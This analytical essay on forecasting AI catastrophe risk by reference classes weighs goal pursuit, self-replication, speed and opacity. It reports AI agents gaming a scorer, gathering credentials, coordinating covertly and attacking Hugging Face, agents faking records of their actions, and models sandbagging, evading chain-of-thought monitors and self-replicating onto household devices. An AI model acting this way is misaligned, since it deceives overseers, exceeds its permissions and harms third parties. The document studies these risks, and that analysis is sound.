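Another argument is that comparisons become less useful gradually as things become less alike, with no point at which they suddenly become useless. Yudkowsky concedes part of this in his dialogue. Someone who has watched many people sleep can predict that the next person will sleep for about eight hours, and can make the same guess about a cat with less confidence. The character Plato answers that a poor estimate may still be the best one available. His opponent replies that when a new thing could belong to many different reference classes, the estimate may not be a good one. In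 a comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson called the inside and outside views two ends of a continuum, with longer chains of inference at the inside end.

If usefulness fades, the forecaster should become less confident, but the similarity-weighted formula cannot show this. Hanson handled the problem separately, by estimating a probability of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth jumps would not continue.

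### Testing an abstraction on familiar cases

Abstractions are easy to invent, so Hanson wanted people to test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. For example, an astronomer who proposes a new kind of matter to fill voids in the distant universe should first ask where it might turn up nearby. Yudkowsky asked how anyone following this advice could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence, using only abstractions testable before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

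Yudkowsky's other objection was that several abstractions usually fit the same record. Moore's Law might describe how computing power grows with time, what rising investment buys with diminishing returns, or what human researchers achieve by thinking at human speed. All three fit the history of the chip industry, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if the researchers themselves ran on the latest chips. The record cannot show which prediction is right, because every engineer in it thought at human speed.

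Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement when they stopped arguing about method. Hanson had suggested the inventor Douglas Engelbart as a past case resembling a self-improving AI, a comparison Yudkowsky found flabbergasting. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built computer tools partly to help it build better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to outcompeting the rest of the economy.

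Yet when Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, Yudkowsky agreed with all of them. For example, the gap grows if past wins make future wins easier, and shrinks if rivals can copy what the leader learns. Hanson used differences in copying to explain why our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, while the benefits of farming and industry spread more evenly. Yudkowsky added other factors, including how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He thought this feedback and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not.

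At this point both were naming features, saying how each would affect the outcome, and pointing to cases that had or lacked it. They still disagreed about AI, because Hanson saw no reason to think AIs have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers. But that question is much narrower than whether AI resembles farming, and evidence about how AI developers compete could help answer it.

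Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed about what to trust when the evidence runs out. Hanson preferred abstractions that many researchers had tested, even if AI was far outside the range of those tests. Yudkowsky preferred a causal argument about the new case, even if nobody had tested it. Hanson's preference seems right when there is no specific reason to think the causes have changed, since untested causal stories are easy to make up. When a known cause is about to change a great deal, Yudkowsky's preference looks better because the old tests no longer cover the case.

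### Similarity in which respects?

In the early 1970s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman made a point similar to Hanson's about the hammer in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He argued that calling two things similar means little until we say in what respects, and that the respects that matter depend on who is comparing them and why. At an airport, a spectator might group suitcases by shape and colour, while a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going, and the pilot cares about their weight.

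Goodman showed that we can't avoid choosing which properties matter by counting every property that two things share. Suppose that belonging to any group of things counts as a property. In a world with three objects, any two of them belong together to two groups, the pair itself and the group of all three. In a world with n objects, any two belong together to 2ⁿ⁻² groups. Every pair therefore shares the same number of properties, so by this count a hammer is as similar to a cloud as to another hammer.

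This undermines weighting reference classes by overall resemblance. A forecaster who says that advanced AI is, on the whole, most like other technologies has already chosen a few properties to count, perhaps without noticing. Goodman made a similar point about prediction. The future will resemble the past in some respects whatever happens, so believing that it will doesn't help until we know which respects to expect.

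### When an analogy supports a prediction

Goodman's argument shows that a forecaster has to name features, but not which ones. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse took up that question in the 1960s in *Models and Analogies in Science*, which distinguishes horizontal relations (likenesses between two cases) from vertical relations (connections between features within one case).

An old argument for life on the moon shows why the separation matters. Like the earth, the moon is a large, solid, round body that turns on its axis and gets heat and light from the sun, and we could easily add to this list of horizontal likenesses. The vertical relations connect the earth's features to its inhabitants. Life on earth depends on air and liquid water, which the moon's surface lacks. Hesse held that the vertical relations should be causal and that the new case must not lack anything essential to them,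 so a single essential difference can defeat the argument no matter how many likenesses there are.

The similarity-weighted formula would instead give the moon a 100% chance of life if the earth were the only past case. To get a sensible answer, we need other cases, preferably lifeless bodies without air or water, or we have to reject the earth as a guide altogether.

In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha asks people who argue by analogy to state how the shared features are connected to the predicted one in the familiar case, and then to check whether anything they know about the new case would stop that connection from holding there. If the connection is causal, they need to consider what caused the outcome and what might have prevented it. A forecaster who compares the arrival of AI with the arrival of humans among other animals should therefore ask what might have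 saved the species that died out, and whether people have it.

Bartha also discusses a prediction that succeeded without a known mechanism. In the 1930s a pharmacologist testing drugs against muscle spasms noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S shape. He and his colleagues had previously seen this only with morphine, so he guessed that meperidine would also relieve pain. Tests on animals and then on people showed that he was right. A curved tail does not relieve pain, so in the terms used here it was a surface feature, but it was a good sign that the two drugs worked on the body in the same way.

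This counts in Hanson's favour. A feature that has no effect on the outcome can still help to predict it if it marks something that does. But the link between the marker and the cause may not hold in the new case. A drug might curve the tails of mice for a reason unrelated to pain relief, so it was sensible to test meperidine before giving it to patients.

### Carrying a result to a new setting

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when researchers can carry a result from one setting to another, a problem they call transportability. In one of their examples, researchers have run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older. Suppose that it prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 younger patients and 30 per 1,000 older ones. If 20% of the patients in Los Angeles are older, the average there is 14. If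 half of New York's patients are older, the researchers should expect an average of 20. They keep the result for each age group and change only the proportions:

effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in that group in Los Angeles × that group's share in New York)

This assumes that the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities.

In a second example, the researchers have recorded each patient's language skills instead of age. Skill rises with age but has no effect on health, and the two cities differ in average skill. If New Yorkers learn languages earlier and the two populations are equally old, the difference is irrelevant and the researchers should expect 14 in New York too. If New Yorkers score differently because they are older, the difference indicates that the effect will change. The researchers cannot tell which is true from the language scores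 alone, so they have to know why the cities differ.

Pearl and Bareinboim handle such problems with a diagram that has an arrow from each cause to its effects. They mark every variable whose causes might differ between the settings. A marked difference creates a problem only if it can still influence the outcome after the researchers account for what they measured, such as age. If the outcome itself is marked, because patients in the new setting respond differently in some unknown way, the researchers can't calculate the answer from the old results alone and need data from the new setting.

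In these terms, a striking difference between past cases and AI adds to the bias of a reference class only if some causal path connects it to the outcome. In the case of Moore's Law, AI changes how fast chip designers think, which affects how fast chips improve. Past data include no variation in thinking speed, so they can't be used to estimate its effect.

Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed how to fill that gap. Hanson preferred to start with a model that treats research labour as a single quantity, combining the number of workers, their hours and how fast they think. Yudkowsky replied that nine women cannot have a baby in one month. Many kinds of work must be done in sequence, which faster workers can shorten when extra workers cannot. He added that anyone with computers a hundred times faster could run more researchers or faster ones, and would choose the better mix. If he is right, past data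 on the number of researchers can give a lower bound on the effect of speed, but not an estimate of its size. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed differently from the amount of labour.

### A test for causal features

A forecaster can combine these ideas into a test to run before she gives a feature any weight.

1. Name the mechanism through which the feature affects the outcome. If the feature is only a marker, name the cause it marks and explain why the link should hold in the new case.
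2. Say whether the feature makes the outcome more likely or less likely.
3. Name cases that had the feature and cases that lacked it, as alike as possible in other ways, and compare what happened.

The direction of the effect matters because a feature that could push either way can explain any result afterwards. The comparison guards against mechanisms that sound convincing but make little difference in practice. A feature that passes is a reasonable candidate for extra weight, though only a record of forecasts could show whether such weights improve accuracy.

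A forecaster might want to know whether a newly introduced snake will wipe out an island's birds. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds within a few decades. Two candidate features are the snake's body size and the absence of predators.

Body size could affect how much harm a predator does, since larger predators eat more and can kill larger prey. But smaller predators often breed faster and can reach more nests, so it is unclear whether larger size means more harm. The cases do not help much either, because both rats weighing a few hundred grams and much heavier cats have helped to exterminate birds on many islands.

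The absence of predators is a better candidate for a causal feature, but the phrase covers two mechanisms that make extinction more likely. If nothing on the island eats the snake, its numbers can grow unchecked. And if the birds evolved without similar predators, they may not know how to hide their nests or escape. Comparing the island with the snake's native range in Australia and New Guinea cannot separate the two effects, because there the snake has predators and the birds have long lived alongside it.

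Rats offer a better comparison, because some islands already had native rats or land crabs, which also raid nests, before ships brought new kinds of rat. In the 1980s the ecologist Ian Atkinson reported that birds on these islands had generally suffered less from the introduced rats than birds on other islands. The introduced predator was much the same, which suggests that the birds' experience with nest raiders explains the difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because native rats and crabs might also have kept the introduced rats' numbers down.

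The choice of feature can greatly change the forecast. Suppose the forecaster has records of 60 introduced predators, with these invented figures.

| Birds' past experience | Predator's size compared with the snake | Introductions | Severe bird losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived with similar predators | Similar | 20 | 1 |
| Lived with similar predators | Different | 20 | 1 |
| No similar predators | Similar | 5 | 3 |
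| No similar predators | Different | 15 | 9 |

The base rate for all 60 cases is 23%. If the new island's birds have no experience of similar predators and the forecaster matches cases on body size alone, she gets 4 losses in 25 cases, or 16%. If she matches on the birds' experience alone, she gets 12 in 20, or 60%. Size made no difference among birds of either kind. The size-matched rate is low only because most of those cases happen to come from islands where the birds were used to predators. Matching on both features also gives 60%, but from 5 cases instead of 20, so adding the surface feature discards three quarters of the relevant evidence.

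Whether a feature passes the test depends on the outcome being forecast. If the forecaster wanted to know how badly an introduced grazing animal would trample the island's plants, body size would pass easily, since heavier animals do more damage with each step. A feature of AI could likewise raise the chance of takeover but have little effect on the chance of extinction, so a forecaster has to run the test separately for each outcome.

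## Do goal pursuit, self-replication, speed and opacity deserve extra weight?

Goal pursuit, self-replication, speed and opacity could each plausibly lead to catastrophe, but each is also found in many things that have done little harm. A forecaster therefore has to test whether each feature is causal, then ask how far current AI systems have it and why some people doubt that it matters.

### Goal pursuit

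Here, a system pursues a goal if it works towards some result and tries another way when something blocks it, as a hungry rat looks for a hole when it meets a wall. Such a system also tries to get round people's attempts to restrain it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more access and no interruptions, an idea AI theorists call instrumental convergence.

Freitas-Groff notes that if this idea is right, it should hold for other intelligent beings too, so forecasters can check it against past cases. The results are mixed. Many corporations seek growth and lobby against rules that limit them, but plenty of small-business owners don't want to expand. The Dutch East India Company had its own soldiers and warships, and in 1621 it conquered the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade, killing, enslaving or driving out most of the inhabitants. A modern spice company seeks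 profit just as much, but it has no army and has to obey the law. Dogs also pursue goals persistently, but they are mostly harmless because people are stronger and have bred them to be friendly. Goal pursuit seems dangerous mainly in powerful things that nobody can restrain.

The best evidence about AI comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to keep the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) off the internet and apart from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face,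 a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not check the results in detail. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer, and 66 as also having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might help the group. Instrumental convergence would predict this. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's scorer never ran the check they were trying to beat.

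Some people think the incident is less significant. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were just completing a task, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, the agents had no lasting aims of their own and were only trying to pass a test, as people had told them to. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents often reasoned about evading automated checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. This is a fair reason to doubt that the agents were plotting against anyone. It is less reassuring about goal pursuit, because an agent can do harm without malice, as the Dutch East India Company did in pursuit of nutmeg.

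OpenAI's other findings give more support to the doubters. The agents got in each other's way, and a few refused to take part. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. The figure comes from the company that sells the product and covers one kind of test, but it suggests that how people deploy a model can matter as much as the model's tendency to pursue goals.

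Goal pursuit deserves extra weight, but a forecaster who scores it yes or no will treat a sheepdog and a conquering army as equally good guides to AI. It would be better to score how much something can do to achieve its goals when someone objects.

### Self-replication

Anything that copies itself can turn one failure into many, and people have to remove every copy to be rid of it. A single copy that doubled unchecked every three days would become over a billion copies after 90 days.

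The two main polio vaccines offer an unusually close comparison for judging the effect of self-replication, because both come from the same virus and protect against the same disease. One contains killed virus, which cannot multiply. The other, taken by mouth, contains a weakened live virus that multiplies in the gut and can pass to other people. Where few people are immune, the weakened virus has sometimes circulated long enough to regain its power to paralyse, and in recent years such strains have paralysed more people than wild polio has. The killed vaccine cannot start such an outbreak, and the ability to multiply is the obvious explanation for the difference. But the live vaccine has also prevented millions of cases of paralysis, so self-replication made a bad outcome possible but not common.

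Other replicators range from harmless to disruptive. Wheat and baker's yeast have multiplied on a vast scale, to people's benefit. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer initially doubled in number every 8.5 seconds and reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. It put cash machines out of service and delayed flights, although its code only made it spread.

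The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models have the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 tasks that test these skills, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies on new machines and keeping those copies running.

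AISI's tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and AISI thought the models it tested would probably fail in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in sequence undetected. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate or that it would try to do so unprompted, which AISI had not seen any model do. The tests are more useful for ruling the ability out because, according to AISI, a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own.

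*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports a test of the whole replication process instead of its parts, and concludes that existing systems could already replicate themselves. But copying itself in a test does not show that a system can find money and machines and stay hidden while people try to remove it.

The most recent evidence is a study that the AI developer Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic tested whether models could find poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading without help. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and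 stronger models completed it after Anthropic removed some of the security barriers. Anthropic expects small models to complete it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not shown an AI system spreading by itself across real household devices.

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, describes self-replicating AI as a less novel threat than it seems. Computer worms have existed since the 1980s, and people have always managed to limit the damage. Anthropic also expects AI replicators to spread slowly, perhaps taking days to double where the Slammer worm took seconds. But an AI system could work out how to run on an unfamiliar kind of machine, whereas an ordinary worm can attack only the kinds its author prepared it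 for.

Self-replication may also matter less for AI than for viruses, because people already copy AI systems. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its July tests, so none of them had to replicate to reach large numbers. Self-replication would mainly make AI harder to get rid of. The attack on Hugging Face faded after many of the agents' runs ended at the same time on 12 July, and the company shut out the rest the next day. Agents with copies on other people's machines could have carried on. A forecaster should therefore score how hard a replicator is to remove, which would make worms and invasive species better guides to AI than wheat.

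### Speed

Speed can mean that a system acts fast or that each version is much better than the last. A fast-acting system can do harm before anyone has time to react. When systems improve fast, safeguards that worked on one version may fail on the next.

Speed seems to be dangerous when a system can do many things and nobody has prepared a way to interrupt it. On 1 August 2012 a faulty automated trading program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. In another episode involving automated trading, on 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and regained most of the loss within about half an hour. A five-second halt in an important futures market helped stop the fall. The financial system survived both episodes, partly because exchanges can suspend trading and cancel trades. Airbags act far faster than any driver and save lives,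 because they do only one thing.

AI systems already work much faster than people at some tasks. AISI reports that models can write instructions for a laboratory experiment within seconds, a task that takes an expert several hours. In July 2026, 53 agents were posting on the message board within three hours of the first message. The agents took about a day to spread widely through Hugging Face's systems after first getting access to its servers.

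Even so, speed explains little of OpenAI's delay in noticing. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The people handling a related security incident in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI has since introduced something like the exchanges' trading halts. It expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, and it eventually wants shutdowns to be automatic.

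Fast improvement has an even less consistent record as a sign of danger, because the danger clearly depends on what is improving. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and by 1952 the United States had tested one nearly 700 times as powerful. Computer chips have improved by a much larger factor with no comparable danger, and chess programs went from losing to good amateurs to beating every human without hurting anyone.

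Some dangerous AI abilities are improving fast. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest hacking-related tasks that models complete half the time. This estimate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months or faster. In 2026, AISI said it was doubling every few months and that the pace had increased.

Skeptics can point out that these are well-defined test tasks, and AISI warns that the trends are not forecasts and may not carry over exactly to other fields. Safeguards can also improve quickly. When AISI's experts tried to get dangerous biological information out of two models released six months apart, the later one took about 40 times as much effort. But they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. More capable models were hardly any better protected, with capability accounting for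 only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack, so safeguards seem to improve only when developers work on them.

Fast action deserves some weight, especially when nobody can interrupt the system. Fast improvement affects the weights mostly by making the record of present AI systems out of date. AISI's 2025 figures cover models released up to October of that year. If hacking ability doubles every few months, it has doubled several times since then. Forecasters who weight present AI systems heavily because they most resemble advanced AI should reduce that weight as the gap between the two grows.

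### Opacity

A system is opaque if even its makers cannot explain how it produces its behaviour. Opacity can hide a fault until the harm has happened, and it makes the fault harder to fix, though opacity does no damage by itself.

Among drugs, opacity is a poor guide to danger. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but scientists did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still argue about how they work. Both have been very useful and fairly safe. The sedative thalidomide, whose mechanism was also unknown when it went on sale in the 1950s, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. But understanding a drug's mechanism does not guarantee that it is safe. The makers of the painkiller Vioxx designed it to block a particular enzyme, and withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and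 strokes.

Drug companies can manage without fully understanding a drug because they can give it to thousands of people in trials, count what happens, and withdraw it if problems appear. Trials might be less reliable for AI because a model, unlike a drug, might behave differently in order to pass. AISI found that models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to (sandbagging). It searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model that reasoned openly about sandbagging unprompted, though in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

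Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models and are trying to make the models less opaque. AISI trained classifiers called probes to recognise sandbagging from a model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the model's output and written reasoning got worse as tasks became harder. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task.

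Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes while solving a problem. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI said this had become harder. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control what it writes in its notes better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage without OpenAI's monitors noticing.

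OpenAI cautioned that the findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also saw no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests that the problem may mostly affect tasks that need little reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that other experts were more worried about the trend. They feared that Astra's looped design, which lets a model run more of its computation internally before writing anything down, will spread to other companies and eventually make models' reasoning impossible to read.

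The July incident gives some support to the view that opacity gets too much attention. The agents often wrote down what they were doing. OpenAI had monitors that could read these notes, but wasn't running them on those tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

But Wijk and colleagues ran into a different kind of opacity when they tried to work out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to rely heavily on AI to read them. The AI made errors that they did not catch for some time. About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents had faked the record of their own actions. Even if people can understand every sentence a system writes, the system is opaque in practice if there are too many to read and some are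 false.

Opacity would deserve almost no extra weight if drugs were the only evidence. It deserves more for AI if models can behave differently when tested, because testing made opaque drugs acceptable.

### How much the features overlap

The four features overlap. A model that is better at finishing long tasks will probably also be better at pursuing goals and copying itself. In animals, goal pursuit, self-replication and opacity occur together, because animals seek food, reproduce and have brains that nobody fully understands. If a forecaster counts these three features separately, any animal will match AI on three of the four.

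Overlap between the features can distort the similarity scores. If a forecaster gives each of the four features a weight of 1, a past case with none of them is at a distance of √4 = 2 from advanced AI and has a similarity of 0.14. If the four features are really one trait, the distance should be 1 and the similarity 0.37. Counting the trait four times removes almost two thirds of the case's weight.

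Statisticians have a standard correction, the Mahalanobis distance, which counts correlated features for less. Suppose a case falls short of AI by one standard deviation on each of n features, and every pair of features has the same correlation, r. The corrected distance d is then given by

d² = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With four features, d² is 4 if they are uncorrelated, 1.6 if each pair has a correlation r of 0.5, and 1 if they always occur together. But r depends on the cases used to estimate it. The features may rise together across AI models, but not across viruses, corporations and trading programs, where one feature often appears without the others.

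It also helps to compare the mechanisms. Self-replication, speed and opacity can all allow a problem to grow before people stop it. If something doubles every D days and people take T days to notice and remove it, the number of copies by then is

2^(T/D)

Opacity lengthens T, the time people take to act, and speed shortens D, the doubling time. If the doubling time is three days, people who act within 9 days face 8 copies, and people who take 30 days face about 1,000. If the doubling time is half as long, people who take 30 days face about a million. So each feature matters much more when the others are present.

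The distance formula misses this because it adds up each feature's contribution separately. One remedy is to replace self-replication, speed and opacity with a single feature: whether the thing can spread or do damage faster than people can find and stop it. Slammer would score high on this and aspirin low. Goal pursuit should stay separate, because it affects what a system does with its opportunities and whether it resists removal.

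### What the list leaves out

The table compares some of the cases on the original four features, and adds a column for whether people can stop them.

| Case | Pursues goals | Copies itself | Acts faster than people | Hard to understand | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large corporation | Yes | No | No | Partly | Usually |
| Trading program | Narrowly | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
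| Live polio vaccine | No | Yes | No | Partly | Usually |
| Aspirin before 1971 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Farm sheep | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brown tree snake on Guam | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not so far |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, after a delay |

The sheep, which are kept for wool, have the same entries for all four features as the snake that exterminated birds on Guam. Something missing from the list must explain the difference, and part of it is how capable a thing is compared with whatever it threatens. Guam's birds were as defenceless against the snake as many large animals were against the first human hunters they met. Most people who worry about advanced AI would make this advantage central to their argument, but none of the four features measures it directly.

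Another difference is that people bred the sheep for tameness over thousands of years. Developers also select AI models for good behaviour, which should lower the risk, but selection doesn't always work. In 1957 bees escaped from a breeding programme in Brazil that was meant to produce better honey-makers, and their aggressive descendants had reached Texas by 1990. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack, and that training had reinforced them.

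OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is good evidence that selection can work. It is weakened because Astra also became better at keeping incriminating material out of its notes, so a forecaster can't be sure how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better concealment. How much selection by people reduces the risk therefore depends partly on opacity.

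AI also depends on electricity, chips and repairs that people provide, whereas the snake needs nothing from the people of Guam. An AI system that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply, unless machines had already taken over the work. This dependence makes extinction less likely, but does much less to prevent a takeover, because a system in control could keep people working. Dependence protects people less when there are substitutes. People who hunted mammoths depended on them, but could eat other animals once the mammoths were gone. The household devices in Anthropic's study would similarly free an AI system from any particular data centre, though not from the power grid.

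Finally, people can correct some things after they go wrong. Drug companies withdraw drugs, exchanges halt trading, and courts can fine or break up corporations. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the weights (the numbers that define a model) of the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and began monitoring more of its tests. Its first attempt at a correction, in early July, had worked less well. It rebuilt the system the agents used to communicate, which wiped their message board, but by 8 July agents had set up another.

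In the table, correctability (whether people can stop a thing) separates the snake from the other cases better than any of the original features. But hindsight exaggerates how useful this is, since we call the snake unstoppable partly because we know nobody has stopped it. For advanced AI, a forecaster has to judge correctability before the outcome is known. She can ask who has the authority to shut a system down, whether that person would find out in time, and whether copies would survive elsewhere. These questions also cover most of what matters about speed, opacity and self-replication, so a forecaster who gives correctability its own weight should reduce the weights on those three.

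## What weights have people used for AI, and how far do they move the estimate?

After scoring past cases on features such as goal pursuit, a forecaster still has to decide how much each class should count. People often express their conclusions as P(doom), their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), and each figure reflects one person's judgment about questions such as how hard AI will be to control. A few people have written down their weights, so others can check how much the weights affect the estimate.

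### A rate for each class

Freitas-Groff first needed a rate for each class. For newly dominant species, he started with the share of megafauna that died out after humans arrived, about 50% of species and 67% of genera (groups of closely related species). Another 16% of all mammal species could die out within a century, according to a projection from their current status.

To average over other intelligent species, he divided the human figures by 8, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species, which turns 50% into 6.25% and 0.11%. He also included mammals people had introduced to islands. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters did not raise it.

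Humans did most of this damage over thousands of years, so a fifty-year forecast also needs an assumption about how fast AI would act. Freitas-Groff uses two and weights them equally. If AI moves at the pace of a biological species, it does roughly no harm in fifty years, because humans did none in their first fifty. If harm instead depends on how much computation a species or an AI has performed, he estimates that AI could catch up with human history within fifty years, so the full human figures apply. Estimates for this class range from 0 to 67%, and much of that range comes from the assumption about speed.

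For inventions, he listed those that might have looked like extinction threats when they were new. None killed everyone, so the estimate depends on the prior, which keeps it above zero, and on how many inventions he counts. Three ways of counting give 0.6%, 5% and 6.3%.

For alleged threats, he averaged sixteen estimates of yearly risk. They range from about 1 in 90,000 for bioterrorism to a probability with more than 600 zeros after the decimal point for the collapse of the vacuum of space. He left out figures based only on intuition.

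The rate for present AI systems is the least well supported. Freitas-Groff fitted several statistical distributions to the deaths recorded in a public database of AI incidents, then estimated how often each would produce eight billion deaths in a year. Nine of his twelve versions give zero, so the entire rate comes from the other three. Those all use a Pareto distribution, in which enormous events are rare but not negligible. None of the twelve passes a test of fit, and he calls the results very tenuous.

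These are his figures for extinction within fifty years:

| Class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Present AI systems | 0 | 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Alleged extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

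The figures for products measure serious defects, not extinctions. For example, 58.5% is the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years.

Freitas-Groff's report also contains some errors. The mean for species is 6.69% in the summary but 8.24% in the body. For present AI systems, the geometric mean is above the highest estimate, which is impossible. The table lists the highest estimate as 0.104%, which looks like the ten-year figure in the wrong row. The highest yearly estimate is about 0.01%, or 0.52% over fifty years. The geometric mean is also higher than the arithmetic mean, because he replaced the nine zeros with the smallest positive estimate for the geometric mean but kept them as zeros for the arithmetic mean.

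### Two ways of averaging

An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by how many there are. A geometric mean multiplies n estimates and takes the nth root, which is the same as averaging them on a logarithmic scale. For 10% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%. Freitas-Groff takes the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, which makes little difference when the probabilities are small.

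Across all his classes, the average risk of extinction within fifty years is 3.75% with arithmetic means and 0.032% with geometric means, a difference of more than 100 times.

There is a fairly good argument for the arithmetic mean. If the forecaster thinks that one of the classes is the right guide, and her weights are her probabilities for each class, it follows from the laws of probability that she should multiply each rate by its weight and add up the results. A geometric mean makes more sense if the estimates are noisy measurements of one quantity, some too high and some too low by similar multiples. The share of megafauna that humans wiped out and the yearly chance of an asteroid strike do not look like measurements of the same quantity.

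But one high estimate can dominate the arithmetic mean. A class with a rate of 67% adds 6.7 percentage points even with only a tenth of the weight. The geometric mean is instead sensitive to low estimates, and a single zero makes it zero, so Freitas-Groff had to replace the zeros.

By default, he weights the measures within each class equally. He gives less weight to largely redundant measures, such as two routes to the same estimate, and occasionally gives more to one that seems intuitively strong. Across classes, he gives the most weight to species, then to alleged threats, and far less to the other classes. The numbers are in a spreadsheet that he invites readers to copy and change.

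This ranking is partly like weighting by causal features, because it puts a shared mechanism above an obvious resemblance. Freitas-Groff thinks AI fits most obviously among inventions, but he gives that class little weight. He favours species partly because he thinks most arguments about the danger of AI are about intelligence, so they should also apply to intelligent animals. However, he sets the size of the weights by intuition.

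He concludes that an existential risk in the single or low double digits is consistent with the reference classes. Only the loss of megafauna to humans supports a much higher chance of extinction. He reports a higher mean for takeover, 16% to 26%, but the upper figure is probably another mistake. It is supposed to be a geometric mean over fifty years, but the same method gives 0.8% over ten years and 3.3% over AI's whole lifetime.

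### Weights for predicting how AI will behave

The best-known numerical weights are for a different question. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, starts from his earlier argument that AI systems often gain abilities nobody designed, just because developers make them larger. If so, a forecaster who studies only today's systems will miss important changes. He uses "anchor" for anything that can guide predictions about future systems, and in a follow-up post he gives each anchor a weight.

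| Anchor | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 5% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 4% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 3% |
| Corporations | 0.2 | 2% |
| Biological systems | 0.2 | 2% |
| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 1% |

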